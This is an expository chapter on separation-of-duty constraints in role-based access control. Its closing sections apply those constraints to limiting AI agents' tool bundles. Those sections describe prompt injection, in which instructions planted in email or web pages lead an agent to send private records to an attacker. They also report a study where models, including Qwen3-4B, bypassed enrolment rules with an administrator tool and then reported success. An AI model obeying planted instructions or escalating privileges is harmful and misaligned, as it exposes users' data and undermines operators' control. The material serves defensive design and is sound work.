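The hierarchy also changes which constraints are stricter. Every member of r4 also belongs to r1 and r2, so the constraint in Set A that forbids a user from having all of r1, r2, r4 and r5 has the same effect as one that forbids having both r4 and r5. To compare two constraints of this kind, Chen and Li first expand each constraint's list of roles by adding every role junior to one already on it. One constraint is at least as strict as another exactly when its expanded list is contained in the other's.

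In Set B, the exclusion between r3 and r4 expands to r1, r2, r3 and r4. This list contains r1, r2 and r3, so the three-way exclusion in Set A is stricter than the pairwise exclusion in Set B. An administrator who replaced the three-way exclusion with the pairwise one, expecting a tighter rule, would allow the user to hold r1, r2 and r3 together.

### When pairwise exclusions are not enough

Set A uses a three-way exclusion, but Set C works with only pairs, so larger exclusions in that system only avoid unnecessary strictness. In other hierarchies, only larger exclusions work.

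Chen and Li prove this with three roles, here called Buyer, Receiver and Payer, that carry one permission each. The hierarchy also has three supervisor roles, one senior to Buyer and Receiver, one to Buyer and Payer, and one to Receiver and Payer. Under the policy, nobody may hold all three permissions.

Someone who joins only Buyer, Receiver and Payer holds all three permissions, so the constraints have to forbid this combination. The only pairwise exclusions that could do so are those between two of the three roles. But every two of these roles have a common supervisor role, which an exclusion between them would make unusable. Pairwise exclusions therefore can't implement the policy.

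The constraint smer({Buyer, Receiver, Payer}, 3) does implement the policy. Anyone who violates the policy must belong to all three roles, and no role is senior to all three. Supervisors can keep their role, but they can't also take the remaining role or a second supervisor role, because either would give them all three roles.

The same construction works for any t greater than 2. It uses t roles with one permission each and t senior roles, each senior to a different set of t−1 of the original roles. Any t−1 of the original roles then have a common senior, so the constraints have to forbid all t together and can't forbid any smaller combination. No fixed limit on the size of an exclusion is therefore enough for every hierarchy. For example, software that supports exclusions among at most three roles would fail when t = 4.

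This doesn't contradict the proof by Li and colleagues that pairwise exclusions can enforce every enforceable policy, because the exclusions in their proof may disable senior roles. In the example with three supervisors, excluding every pair would make the supervisor roles unusable and leave only Buyer, Receiver and Payer.

### Changing the hierarchy

If no constraints can implement a policy, the organization has to change the policy, the permissions or the hierarchy. To satisfy e2, the purchasing company has to ensure that its General Manager doesn't inherit both the order and payment permissions.

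The company could split the management post into two roles, one senior to Engineering and the other senior to Finance. Constraints c2 and c3 would work unchanged. They would also stop anyone from holding both management roles, because that person would belong to both Engineering and Finance. The company would need two managers, however. If it can't afford two, it could use exclusion within sessions, which Kuhn suggested combining with audits. The audits would have to catch a manager who orders in one session and pays in another.

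The company could also keep the General Manager role but limit what it inherits, as Sandhu and colleagues do with "private roles". It would create a Private Finance role senior to Finance and move the payment permission into it. Finance staff would join Private Finance, while the General Manager would remain senior only to Finance and Engineering. The manager could then still read the financial records and order goods, but couldn't authorize payments. The exclusions would have to name Private Finance instead of Finance. Because no role is senior to Private Finance, they couldn't make any role unusable unless someone later added a role above it.

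Private roles put a sensitive permission at the top of the hierarchy, where no other role can inherit it. Kuhn's proposal for a Purchaser role instead puts the permission at the bottom so that several roles can share it. The company could use both, with a shared role for ordering and a private one for payment.

Private roles also make the hierarchy larger. When a whole subproject needs private permissions, Sandhu and colleagues duplicate its part of the hierarchy, which in their example turns four roles into eight. Moffett and Lupu object that if employees keep private files, or drafts that their superiors shouldn't see, every user would need a private role. Inheritance reduces the number of permissions administrators have to assign, but the extra roles and more complex hierarchy would offset this benefit.

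Some systems avoid extra roles by blocking the inheritance of particular permissions. Sandhu and colleagues prefer private roles because, with blocking, the hierarchy no longer shows who has which permissions. If the company blocked the General Manager from inheriting the permission to authorize payments, a program that used only the hierarchy would still treat the General Manager as having it, and would still report that e2 could not be implemented.

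*Role Activation Hierarchies* (Sandhu, 1998) proposes two hierarchies, one for the permissions a role inherits and a larger one for the roles its members may activate. Its example is a shop where a Manager may also work as a Cashier, but not in the same session. If Manager inherited from Cashier, nobody could activate Manager without breaking the session rule. Placing Manager above Cashier only in the activation hierarchy solves this without making administrators enrol each manager as a cashier separately. This arrangement doesn't solve the purchasing company's problem, because a session rule can't enforce e2.

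Moffett and Lupu question whether managers should inherit their subordinates' permissions at all. They argue that managers in large organizations who delegate an activity give up the immediate power to carry it out, but keep the right to revoke the delegation and to review the work afterwards. On this view, the General Manager needs permission to read the purchase records but not to order or pay. They base this on their own experience and offer no survey data. They accept some exceptions, such as letting a manager stand in for an absent subordinate if someone reviews the manager's actions later. At the purchasing company, a General Manager who ordered goods and stood in for Finance could pay for their own order before any review.

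They doubted that the remaining uses justified the added complexity of inheritance. However, their criticism applies mainly to hierarchies that follow lines of supervision. The purchasing company's original hierarchy only gives five roles a common junior, Employee. Any two of the five can still be mutually exclusive, and administrators don't have to assign the basic permissions five times.

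## How hard the problem is in practice

The hardness proofs show that for some combinations of roles, permissions and exclusions, no known algorithm can verify the policy in a practical amount of time. They don't show whether any organization has such a combination. An organization can try a SAT solver to find out whether it does. Li and colleagues proved verification hard by translating a form of SAT into it, and they also showed how to translate verification into SAT so that existing solvers can be used.

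### Turning verification into clauses

The translation describes a counterexample, which needs only k−1 users. For each role r and each user i from 1 to k−1, it creates a variable x(i, r), which is true if user i belongs to r. It then writes three kinds of clauses:

1. **Permissions.** For each permission in the policy, at least one of the users belongs to at least one role that carries it.
2. **Exclusions.** For each forbidden combination of roles and each user, the user lacks at least one role in the combination.
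3. **Hierarchy.** For each link from a senior role to a junior one and each user, the user either doesn't belong to the senior role or does belong to the junior one.

Suppose the purchasing company wants to enforce e1, which requires three people for a purchase, with c2, c3 and the constraint smer({Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2). Here k = 3, so the translation considers two users. With six roles, including Employee, it creates 12 variables and 22 clauses:

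| Kind of clause | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | x(1, Engineering) or x(2, Engineering) or x(1, Quality) or x(2, Quality) | 4 |
| Exclusion | not x(1, Quality) or not x(1, Finance) | 8 |
| Hierarchy | not x(1, Engineering) or x(1, Employee) | 10 |

There are eight exclusion clauses because the three constraints forbid four different pairs of roles, and each pair needs a clause for each user.

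A solver could satisfy all 22 clauses by giving user 1 Alice's roles (Warehouse, Finance and Employee) and user 2 Bob's roles (Accounting, Quality and Employee). A satisfying assignment is therefore a counterexample that an administrator can read as a list of people and roles. If the company adds smer({Quality, Accounting, Finance}, 2), the translation gains two clauses that prevent each user from having both Quality and Accounting. No assignment satisfies all 24 clauses, so the constraints enforce e1.

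The number of variables grows slowly, and would be about 3,900 for the roughly 1,300 roles at Dresdner Bank with k = 4. The number of clauses can grow much faster, because the translation has to expand any constraint that allows a user to have some of its listed roles together. For example, a constraint that forbids anyone from having any 10 of 20 roles becomes 184,756 clauses for each user, one for every choice of 10 roles. Li and colleagues point out that this expansion can be exponential, but that it isn't needed if every constraint forbids only having all the roles it lists. Pairwise exclusions all have that form.

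Some constraints that are obvious to people are hard for solvers. Suppose k roles each carry a different one of a policy's k permissions, and every two of those roles are mutually exclusive. The task clearly takes k people. In SAT form, checking whether k−1 people are enough amounts to checking whether k pigeons can fit into k−1 holes without any two sharing a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to rule this out as k grows. The effect is negligible for k = 3 or 4, but a policy that required 20 people could be a problem even with constraints this simple.

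### What solvers have achieved

Li and colleagues expected solvers to handle verification well, based on decades of SAT research rather than tests of their own translation. Chen and Li, whose constraint generator relies on this translation, published no running times.

Some timings are available for a closely related problem, which *Algorithmic Problems in Access Control* (Mousavi, 2014) also translates into SAT. The problem is to choose which roles a user should activate when starting a session, so that the roles provide all the permissions the user needs without breaking any session exclusions. The user may also want as few surplus permissions or active roles as possible.

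If the user doesn't care about surplus permissions or the number of roles, this is the same search as verification for k = 2. Let the required permissions be those in the policy, and let the session exclusions be the exclusion constraints. A valid choice of roles is then a counterexample, because it gives one person every permission in the policy without breaking a constraint. Mousavi doesn't make this connection, but it follows from the definitions.

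Mousavi tested the method on random systems with up to 200 roles, using the zChaff solver on a 3 GHz desktop computer. Earlier work had tested only systems with fewer than 75. Adding roles or deepening the hierarchy had little effect on the running time. For one system with 14 roles and a single constraint, the new translation took 0.005 seconds, while an older one took a minute and a half. The main timings include the search for the best choice of roles, and Mousavi reports that answering a single yes-or-no question is about ten times faster.

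The new translation represents each constraint as a small circuit, instead of expanding it. The circuit counts how many of the listed roles the user has and compares the total with the limit. For a constraint on 20 roles, it needs at most 225 logic gates, which become about 900 clauses, compared with 184,756 in the earlier example. Listing the forbidden combinations is simpler for short constraints such as c1, which needs only three clauses per user.

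Mousavi attributes the older method's slowness to exponential growth, but expanding the constraints probably doesn't explain all of it. A constraint on 14 roles expands into at most 3,432 clauses, which shouldn't take a solver a minute and a half. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the new program works more strongly than the claim that expanding constraints is impractical at this size.

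These results are encouraging for k = 2, but it is unclear how verification would perform at a large organization. Dresdner Bank had more than six times as many roles as the largest test. The tests also used random assignments of permissions to roles, because Mousavi knew of no standard set of realistic examples. Random systems may be easier or harder to verify than those administrators build. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample but must rule out every possibility to confirm that constraints work, so the average time on random systems may be low even if confirmations are slow.

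### When verification is easy

A direct count shows that many policies don't need a sophisticated solver. The count works because a counterexample needs only one role assignment for each permission.

Suppose the policy lists n permissions and each belongs to l roles. For each permission, there are l choices of role and k−1 choices of user. A program therefore has to test at most

(l(k−1))ⁿ

candidates. If one of them satisfies the constraints, it is a counterexample. If none does, the constraints enforce the policy. This bound is a derivation from the definitions, not a result that Li and colleagues state.

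A role hierarchy doesn't increase the bound. If a user inherits a permission, one can replace the senior role with the junior role that carries the permission. The user then has fewer roles, so the replacement can't break an exclusion. The number l therefore needs to include only the roles that carry the permission directly, although the program must still include inherited memberships when it tests the constraints.

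For a policy with four permissions, three roles for each and k = 2, there are 81 candidates. The table gives the number of candidates for longer policies and larger values of k, again with three roles for each permission:

| Permissions in the policy | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 60 million | about 3.5 billion |
| 13 | about 1.6 million | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.5 × 10¹² |
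| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of candidates depends more on how many permissions the policy lists than on the total number of roles, which doesn't appear in the formula. If an organization grows from 130 roles to 1,300 but each permission in the policy still belongs to three of them, the number of candidates stays the same. Even if the number of roles per permission also grows tenfold, a policy with four permissions and k = 2 has only 810,000 candidates. Lengthening the policy from four permissions to 20 increases the number of candidates far more.

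The purchasing company has even fewer candidates, because only the order permission belongs to more than one role. For e1, there are four ways to supply that permission and two ways to supply each of the others, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 candidates.

Real tasks may be short enough for this method. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) cites a loan-origination process with 13 steps and five roles. If each step needed its own permission and each permission belonged to three roles, a program that tested a billion candidates a second would take about two milliseconds for k = 2, 13 seconds for k = 3 and 42 minutes for k = 4. One example can't show how long policies usually are, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume tasks have dozens of sensitive steps.

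One of Mousavi's algorithms applies the same idea to sessions, choosing one role for each required permission and testing the result. It takes polynomial time if the number of required permissions has a fixed limit. Verification also takes polynomial time under that limit, since k can't exceed n. The hardness proof had left this question open because it relied on policies of unlimited length.

Verification is also easy when there are few exclusions, however many permissions the policy lists. Take k = 2, pairwise exclusions and no hierarchy. For each exclusion, a user has to lack at least one of the two roles. A program can try every way of choosing which role to leave out, then give the user all the remaining roles and see whether they provide every permission. With M exclusions, there are at most 2ᴹ choices. The purchasing company's constraints amount to five pairwise exclusions, so there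 are 32 choices. They leave only three sets of roles worth testing:

- Finance alone
- Engineering, Quality and Warehouse
- Engineering, Quality and Accounting

Every other permitted set is a subset of one of these, so it can't provide more permissions. Mousavi gives a more general algorithm of this kind, which also handles hierarchies and larger exclusions. For k = 2, a hard case therefore needs both a long list of permissions and many exclusions.

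### Direct checks, verified constraints and generated constraints

Li and colleagues favour generating constraints, but they also give two arguments for preferring verified constraints to direct safety checks, even though verification is hard.

They first argue that constraints require computationally intensive checks less often than direct enforcement does. Direct enforcement requires a safety check for every new user assignment. Constraints need a new verification only when someone adds a link to the role hierarchy or gives a role one of the policy's permissions.

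The argument is broadly sound, but the list of changes is wrong. Removing a link from the hierarchy can stop constraints from enforcing a policy, but adding one can't. An administrator could already have directly assigned any roles that a user inherits through a new link, so the new hierarchy allows no combination of roles that the old one didn't.

Suppose the company has introduced the Purchaser role below Engineering and Quality, and replaced c2 and c3 with an exclusion between Purchaser and Finance. Someone has forgotten to delete Engineering's own permission to order goods. This does no harm at first, because every engineer also belongs to Purchaser and therefore can't join Finance. An administrator then tries to stop engineers from ordering by removing the link between Engineering and Purchaser. The constraints no longer enforce e2, because an engineer can now join Finance without breaking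 the exclusion, use the leftover permission to order goods, and pay for them.

The organization should therefore verify its constraints again whenever it removes a hierarchy link, gives a role a relevant permission, weakens a constraint, or tightens a policy. Adding a link still requires two fast checks, one that no current user now breaks a constraint and one that every role remains usable.

Even with the corrected list, the time saved depends on how long the safety check takes. At Dresdner Bank, checking one new assignment directly is quick if k is at most 4 or the policy lists only about ten permissions. The first argument is strong only for policies with many permissions and a larger k. Those policies also have the most candidates to examine during verification, but an organization might accept one long computation to avoid a slow check for every new assignment.

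Li and colleagues' second argument is that the difficulty of the safety check depends on the number of users and roles, while the difficulty of verification depends only on the number of roles. They cite Dresdner Bank, which had about 3 roles for every 100 users, and an oral estimate from a workshop in 2000 that 3 to 4 roles per 100 users is typical.

But a smaller input doesn't guarantee less work. For k = 2, the safety check at the bank would examine at most 160,000 role memberships. With three roles for each permission, verification has more candidates than that once the policy has 11 permissions. A good solver may skip most of them, but we can't tell from the ratio of roles to users whether it will.

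The totals are also misleading because verification, like the safety check, can ignore much of the system, including roles that neither carry nor inherit any of the policy's permissions. The difficulty depends on how many users and roles remain for each policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more conclusive comparison would need data from real systems.

The approaches also differ in which assignments they refuse:

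| Approach | Work when a user gets a role | Work when a role gets a permission in the policy | Assignments it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | Examine groups that include the user | Repeat the safety check | Only those that break the policy |
| Verified constraints | Check the user's roles | Verify again | Possibly some harmless ones |
| Generated constraints | Check the user's roles | Generate again | Possibly some harmless ones |

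A direct check allows every safe assignment, which constraints often can't do when k is greater than 2. But it makes each decision depend on everyone else's roles. For example, if Alice has Warehouse and Finance, a direct check of e1 lets Bob have Accounting or Quality but not both, though he could have both if Alice had only Warehouse. An appointment in one department could therefore block a request from another. Constraints treat every user alike and don't need a record of which roles other users hold, so they are easier to apply when departments manage their own staff.

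For short policies, all of this computation is fast, so an organization can use constraints for routine decisions and also run a direct check. The direct check would expose an unsafe state even if someone had forgotten to verify the constraints after changing the permission assignment.

### Assignments that administrators can reach

Verification covers every user assignment that satisfies the constraints, whether or not the organization could reach it. If administrators can add and remove any role membership as long as the result satisfies the constraints, they can reach all of these assignments, including any counterexample. They can start with no memberships and add the ones they need one at a time. Each intermediate assignment contains only part of the final one, so it satisfies the constraints too.

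Many organizations limit what each administrator may do, which may make some counterexamples unreachable, but these limits can be weaker than they look. Suppose the purchasing company drops c3 and instead allows the head of Finance to admit only people who have no other department's role. Someone in Quality then can't join Finance. But if the head of Quality can admit anyone, Bob can join Finance first and Quality second, and end up with both roles even though each administrator followed the rules.

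Deciding whether administrators can reach an unsafe state therefore requires considering the order of their actions as well as the final assignment. The SAT translation above describes only the final assignment. If the solver finds no counterexample, the policy holds whatever order administrators work in, as long as they don't change the permissions, hierarchy or constraints. If it finds one, the organization still has to determine whether its administrative rules would prevent administrators from reaching that assignment.

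### Finding enough people

Constraints can be compatible with the role hierarchy and still leave an organization without enough qualified staff. An organization may also want resiliency, meaning the work can continue when some people are absent.

Suppose the purchasing company wants at least two people able to order goods, at least two able to authorize payment, and nobody able to do both. Alice is qualified for both tasks, Bob only for payment, and Carl only for ordering. If only Bob can authorize payment and only Carl can order goods, nobody can do both, but each task has one person instead of two. Giving Alice both permissions as well is the only way to have two people for each task, so the company can't meet both requirements.

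Bergé and colleagues study this kind of problem in general. Given a list of which users may be authorized for which resources and a set of constraints, they ask whether some authorization satisfies all the constraints and gives every resource at least one user. A resource can be a permission or a role. Their analysis is *parameterized*, meaning that it separates the effect of a usually small quantity, here the number of resources n, from the effect of the rest of the input.

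If every constraint forbids one user from holding a particular pair of resources, the problem is NP-hard, but an algorithm can solve it in time 2ⁿ times a polynomial in the input size, where n is the number of resources. For 13 resources, 2ⁿ is only 8,192. The exponential part doesn't depend on the number of users, so a company with thousands of employees but few sensitive resources may have an easy problem.

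Resiliency requirements make the known guarantee much weaker. Bergé and colleagues prove that the problem remains tractable in their sense if both n and the largest number of users in any requirement are small. Their method groups users by the resources they are eligible for, which gives at most 2ⁿ groups. Users in the same group are interchangeable, so a program can keep a limited number from each group and try every possible authorization for them.

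This removes the exponential dependence on the size of the workforce, but there can still be too many possibilities to check. With four resources and at least two users for each, the bound allows eight users in each of 16 groups, or 128 users in total. Trying every authorization of those users for the four resources could mean checking up to 2⁵¹² possibilities, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm even for this small case, where a SAT solver might do much better.

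Bergé and colleagues have a faster method for a different form of resiliency, where the goal is to grant as many authorizations as possible without breaking pairwise exclusions. It goes through every way of dividing the n resources into groups and takes about 2ⁿ steps for each, again multiplied by a polynomial. Ten resources can be divided in 115,975 ways, which gives about 119 million steps before the polynomial factor. However, maximizing the total number of authorizations may give one task many substitutes and another only one person, so it doesn't guarantee cover for every task.

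Their results also don't cover every separation-of-duty policy. Bergé and colleagues write that a policy requiring k users can be represented by a rule that at least k users each hold at least one permission on its list, but the two are not equivalent. If Alice holds all four purchasing permissions, and Bob and Carl can each order goods, three people hold a permission on the list, but Alice can complete a purchase alone. The representation works when each permission belongs to exactly one user, which resiliency is meant to avoid.

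The purchasing company can still use their framework by treating roles as resources and entering c1, c2 and c3 as pairwise exclusions. Those constraints enforce both e1 and e2 no matter how many people hold each role. The company can then check whether its qualified staff can fill each role with two people. However, the answer may be "no" only because the constraints forbid a harmless arrangement.

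## Ruling out dangerous tool combinations for a single agent

The definitions of separation of duty don't require users to be human. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe AI agents as models that carry out a person's request by calling tools in a loop. To summarize what recent emails said about an event, for example, an agent might search a mailbox, read several messages and write a text file. An organization that runs agents has to decide which tools each one gets. If it grants tools in named bundles, the role-based model fits:

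| Role-based system | Agents |
|---|---|
| User | Agent |
| Role | Tool bundle |
| Permission | Tool permission |
| User assignment | Record of which agents have which bundles |
| Permission assignment | Record of which bundles carry which tool permissions |

This mapping suits an agent considered by itself. It assumes that no tool gives access to another and that agents don't act through one another, which is often false.

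Agents also face prompt injection, an attack that has no close counterpart among employees. An attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page, and the language model can't reliably distinguish them from its user's instructions. If an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out, an attacker can email it an instruction to collect private records and send them to an outside address. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities, because the agent then has no private data to reveal, never reads the instruction, or can't send the data out.

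The organization can therefore adopt the policy

ssod({private, untrusted, send}, 2)

which means that no single agent may have all three. Taking in untrusted content is more a weakness than a permission, but the model only needs labels that each bundle either carries or doesn't.

### Present agents and future agents

An organization can run a safety check to see whether any current agent has all three labels. For 10,000 agents with ten bundles each, a program reads 100,000 entries in a fraction of a second.

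The organization can also ask whether its rules for granting bundles will prevent every future agent from holding a dangerous combination of tools. This is the verification problem, which is coNP-complete even for policies with k = 2 and pairwise exclusions. The question matters more for agents than for employees because an organization can create an agent in seconds for a single task, and several teams may create agents independently.

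Suppose a company has six bundles:

| Bundle | What it does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | Reads the customer database | private |
| Files | Reads internal documents | private |
| Browser | Opens web pages | untrusted, send |
| Inbox | Reads incoming email | untrusted |
| Mailer | Sends email | send |
| Webhook | Posts data to outside services | send |

The browser has two labels because an agent can put private data in the address of a page it requests, which sends that data to whoever runs the website.

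The administrators declare four pairs of bundles mutually exclusive: CRM and Browser, CRM and Mailer, Files and Browser, and Files and Webhook. The company's support agent has CRM and Inbox, and its reporting agent has Files and Mailer. Both satisfy the exclusions, and a scan confirms that neither has all three labels.

Someone then gives the support agent Webhook so it can update an outside ticketing service. The agent now has CRM, Inbox and Webhook, which together carry all three labels, but it still satisfies every exclusion. The same happens if the reporting agent gets Inbox. The scan was correct about the agents as they were then, but the rules never enforced the policy.

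### The exact constraints

To find rules that do, the company can list the minimal dangerous sets, which are the sets of bundles that carry all three labels but would lose one if any bundle were removed. Browser already supplies untrusted and send, so a minimal set that includes it needs only CRM or Files. Without Browser, the untrusted label can come only from Inbox, the send label from Mailer or Webhook, and the private label from CRM or Files, which gives four more sets:

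| Minimal dangerous set | Original exclusion that prevents it |
|---|---|
| CRM, Browser | CRM and Browser |
| Files, Browser | Files and Browser |
| CRM, Inbox, Mailer | CRM and Mailer |
| CRM, Inbox, Webhook | None |
| Files, Inbox, Mailer | None |
| Files, Inbox, Webhook | Files and Webhook |

The exact constraints forbid each of these sets and nothing smaller:

- smer({CRM, Browser}, 2)
- smer({Files, Browser}, 2)
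- smer({CRM, Inbox, Mailer}, 3)
- smer({CRM, Inbox, Webhook}, 3)
- smer({Files, Inbox, Mailer}, 3)
- smer({Files, Inbox, Webhook}, 3)

An agent has all three labels exactly when it breaks at least one of them.

Six bundles form 64 sets, including the empty one, of which 31 are safe and 33 are dangerous. The company could also repair its rules with pairwise exclusions alone, but every such repair refuses some safe sets:

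| Rules | Dangerous sets allowed | Safe sets refused |
|---|---|---|
| The original four exclusions | 2 | 7 |
| The original four, plus CRM–Webhook and Files–Mailer | 0 | 9 |
| CRM and Files each exclusive with Browser and Inbox | 0 | 3 |
| The exact constraints | 0 | 0 |

The seven safe sets that the original exclusions forbid all combine private data with Mailer or Webhook but include no source of untrusted content. An agent that sends renewal notices from the customer database, for example, needs such a set. The four exclusions therefore forbid some safe sets while still allowing some dangerous ones.

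A platform that has access to the labels can check them directly instead of using constraints, as with any policy where k = 2. Constraints are still useful if the software that grants bundles has only their names, or if a team designing an agent wants to know in advance which combinations are allowed.

### Bundles that inherit from other bundles

Suppose the company creates an Outreach bundle for the renewal notices, senior to CRM and Mailer. Outreach inherits the private and send labels, so an agent with only this bundle is safe. But the original exclusion between CRM and Mailer makes Outreach unusable, because every agent with Outreach has both. The exact constraints allow Outreach and need no revision, because an agent with both Outreach and Inbox has CRM, Inbox and Mailer, and so breaks the existing constraint on those three.

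With only Outreach added, the company could still use the pairwise exclusions that separate CRM and Files from Browser and Inbox. It loses that option if it also creates two more bundles:

- Triage, senior to CRM and Inbox, for sorting customers' messages
- Autoreply, senior to Inbox and Mailer, for acknowledging receipt

Each senior bundle has only two labels, but every pair among CRM, Inbox and Mailer now shares a senior bundle. As in Chen and Li's example with three supervisor roles, only a three-way constraint can prevent an agent from having all three while leaving every senior bundle usable.

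The software that checks the constraints has to count inherited bundles. Mousavi describes a loophole in systems that count only the roles a user activates by name. Even if two roles exclude each other, a user can gain the permissions of both by activating a senior of each. Similarly, a program that checks only the names in an agent's configuration would find Outreach and Inbox. Only Inbox appears in the constraint on CRM, Inbox and Mailer, so the program would accept a dangerous agent. Adding every junior bundle to the agent's list before checking it closes the loophole.

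### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline from the company that owns Facebook, is a policy of almost the same form. Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

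In the notation used here, the rule is ssod({A, B, C}, 2), where each session counts as a user. Meta says the rule was inspired by a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser and by the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Property C covers more than sending data out. Suppose the Files bundle could also edit and delete documents. This would make no difference under the company's policy, but under the Rule of Two, Files would have both B and C. An agent with Files and Inbox would then break the rule. That combination is dangerous because an attacker could email the agent instructions to delete the accounts. The minimal dangerous sets would become three pairs (Files with Inbox, Files with Browser, and CRM with Browser) and two triples (CRM and Inbox with either Mailer or Webhook).

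The rule allows an agent to have all three properties in one session under supervision, which means human approval or another reliable form of validation. For example, an email assistant could read the user's whole mailbox and draft replies if a person approved each reply before it went out. In the role-based model, the company would replace Mailer with a bundle that only writes drafts and so doesn't carry the send label. Some of Meta's other designs also remove a property. An assistant that accepts mail only from trusted senders loses A, and one that browses in an isolated environment without private data loses B. Meta acknowledges that approval can fail if users confirm warnings without reading them.

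The limit also resets with each new session, provided the agent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model works from). Exclusion within a session couldn't stop Bob, because he remembered his plan from one session to the next. A model with an empty context retains nothing from earlier sessions, so a per-session limit gives more protection with agents than with people, as long as no files or stored notes carry content from one session to the next.

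Meta also allows some changes of configuration within a session. An agent can start with A and C to search the web, then permanently lose external communication when it gains access to internal systems. Over the whole session it has had all three properties, but the attack requires them in a particular order. The agent has to read the planted instruction, then reach the private data, then send it out, and by the time it can reach the data it can no longer send anything. (Read literally, the example disables only communication. Under the rule's own definition of C, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change internal systems.)

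The order in which an agent gains and loses tools matters. Suppose the support agent reads customer records and incoming mail, gives up CRM and Inbox, and then gets Browser. It never has more than two labels at once, so a scan of its current bundles would always pass. But the records and any instructions planted in the mail are still in its context, and it can now send the records to an attacker's website. This resembles Bob's transfer from Quality to Finance in the middle of a purchase. To prevent it, the company has to count every bundle the agent has had since it started with an empty context, and make exceptions only for changes the company knows are safe.

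Meta warns that satisfying the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that has B and C but takes no untrusted input can still delete the wrong database. Meta intends the rule to supplement the principle of least privilege.

### Choosing bundles for a task

Applying least privilege means choosing bundles that grant the permissions a task needs, with as few extra permissions as possible, without violating an exclusion. This is Mousavi's problem of choosing roles for a session, with bundles in place of roles. The person choosing can also set an upper limit by listing all the permissions the chosen bundles may grant.

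Assigning few roles can conflict with granting few surplus permissions. In an example from Mousavi, a user needs access to the budget and to payroll. The Human Resources role provides both, but also lets the user hire and lay off people. The Finance and Purchasing roles together provide both with only one surplus permission, access to invoices. Someone configuring an agent faces the same choice between one broad administrative bundle and several narrow ones. The narrow ones take longer to set up but give an attacker less to exploit.

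Some tasks cannot be done with any permitted set of tools. Answering customers' emails using their records requires CRM, Inbox and Mailer, and any constraints that enforce the policy forbid that combination. The company has to change the task, for instance by having a person approve each reply.

Finding the smallest surplus is NP-hard even without exclusions, because set cover is a special case. If each bundle contains exactly one unneeded permission that no other bundle has, the surplus equals the number of bundles chosen, so minimizing it means covering the required permissions with as few bundles as possible. Mousavi also proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a surplus within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible, even when a valid choice is known to exist.

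These results are unlikely to matter to someone configuring an agent. Mousavi's method of trying one role for each required permission slowed down exponentially beyond about seven permissions, but a SAT solver remained fast. The solver took less than a second on a sample of his ordinary test systems. He had to deliberately construct cases that were hard for it, and these took between 9 seconds and 19 minutes. They had 125 to 350 roles and roughly 1,000 to 4,500 required permissions, and few agents would need even a thousand permissions for one task.

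Determining which permissions a task needs is harder. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, which may change. If a user wants an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's context and working out its permissions again is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. Keeping the context means deciding on new permissions while untrusted text may still be influencing the agent.

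### Whether agents choose the narrowest tool

An organization could avoid this work by giving agents broad access and relying on them to use the least powerful tool that will do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario had a user's request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own, so an agent never needed the more powerful ones.

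Agents had up to five turns. Every lower-privilege tool failed on the agent's first call, with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, but worked if the agent tried it again. The higher-privilege tools always worked. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

In one scenario, the user wanted to enrol a student who had met all the prerequisites. A small model, Qwen3-4B, submitted the enrolment through the advising system, which was briefly unavailable. Instead of trying again, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, then reported success.

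Six of the eleven models in the main test made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an error. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

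The overall rates depend on this design. Tools don't usually fail on every first call, so agents in ordinary use would probably escalate less often. It is also debatable whether an agent makes a mistake by turning to a stronger tool after two others have failed, although in these scenarios a retry would have worked. Yang and colleagues note that they used simulated tools and small sets of interchangeable options, which don't reflect the full complexity of real deployments.

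Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One such method lowered the rate for Ministral-8B from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 50.4% to 60.7%, although both became much better at refusing harmful tasks. Instructions to prefer minimal privileges helped, but less so after tools had failed. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Because that model still made such choices in more than a quarter of scenarios, an organization should judge an agent by the tools it has, whatever its instructions tell it to use.

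Another approach is to hide powerful tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives each tool a risk level and a list of facts that must hold before the agent can use it. For instance, an agent can't call the tool for sending email until a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. On the paper's benchmark, planted instructions never got the agent to call a tool it wasn't yet authorized to use, except when planted text could forge the confirmation.

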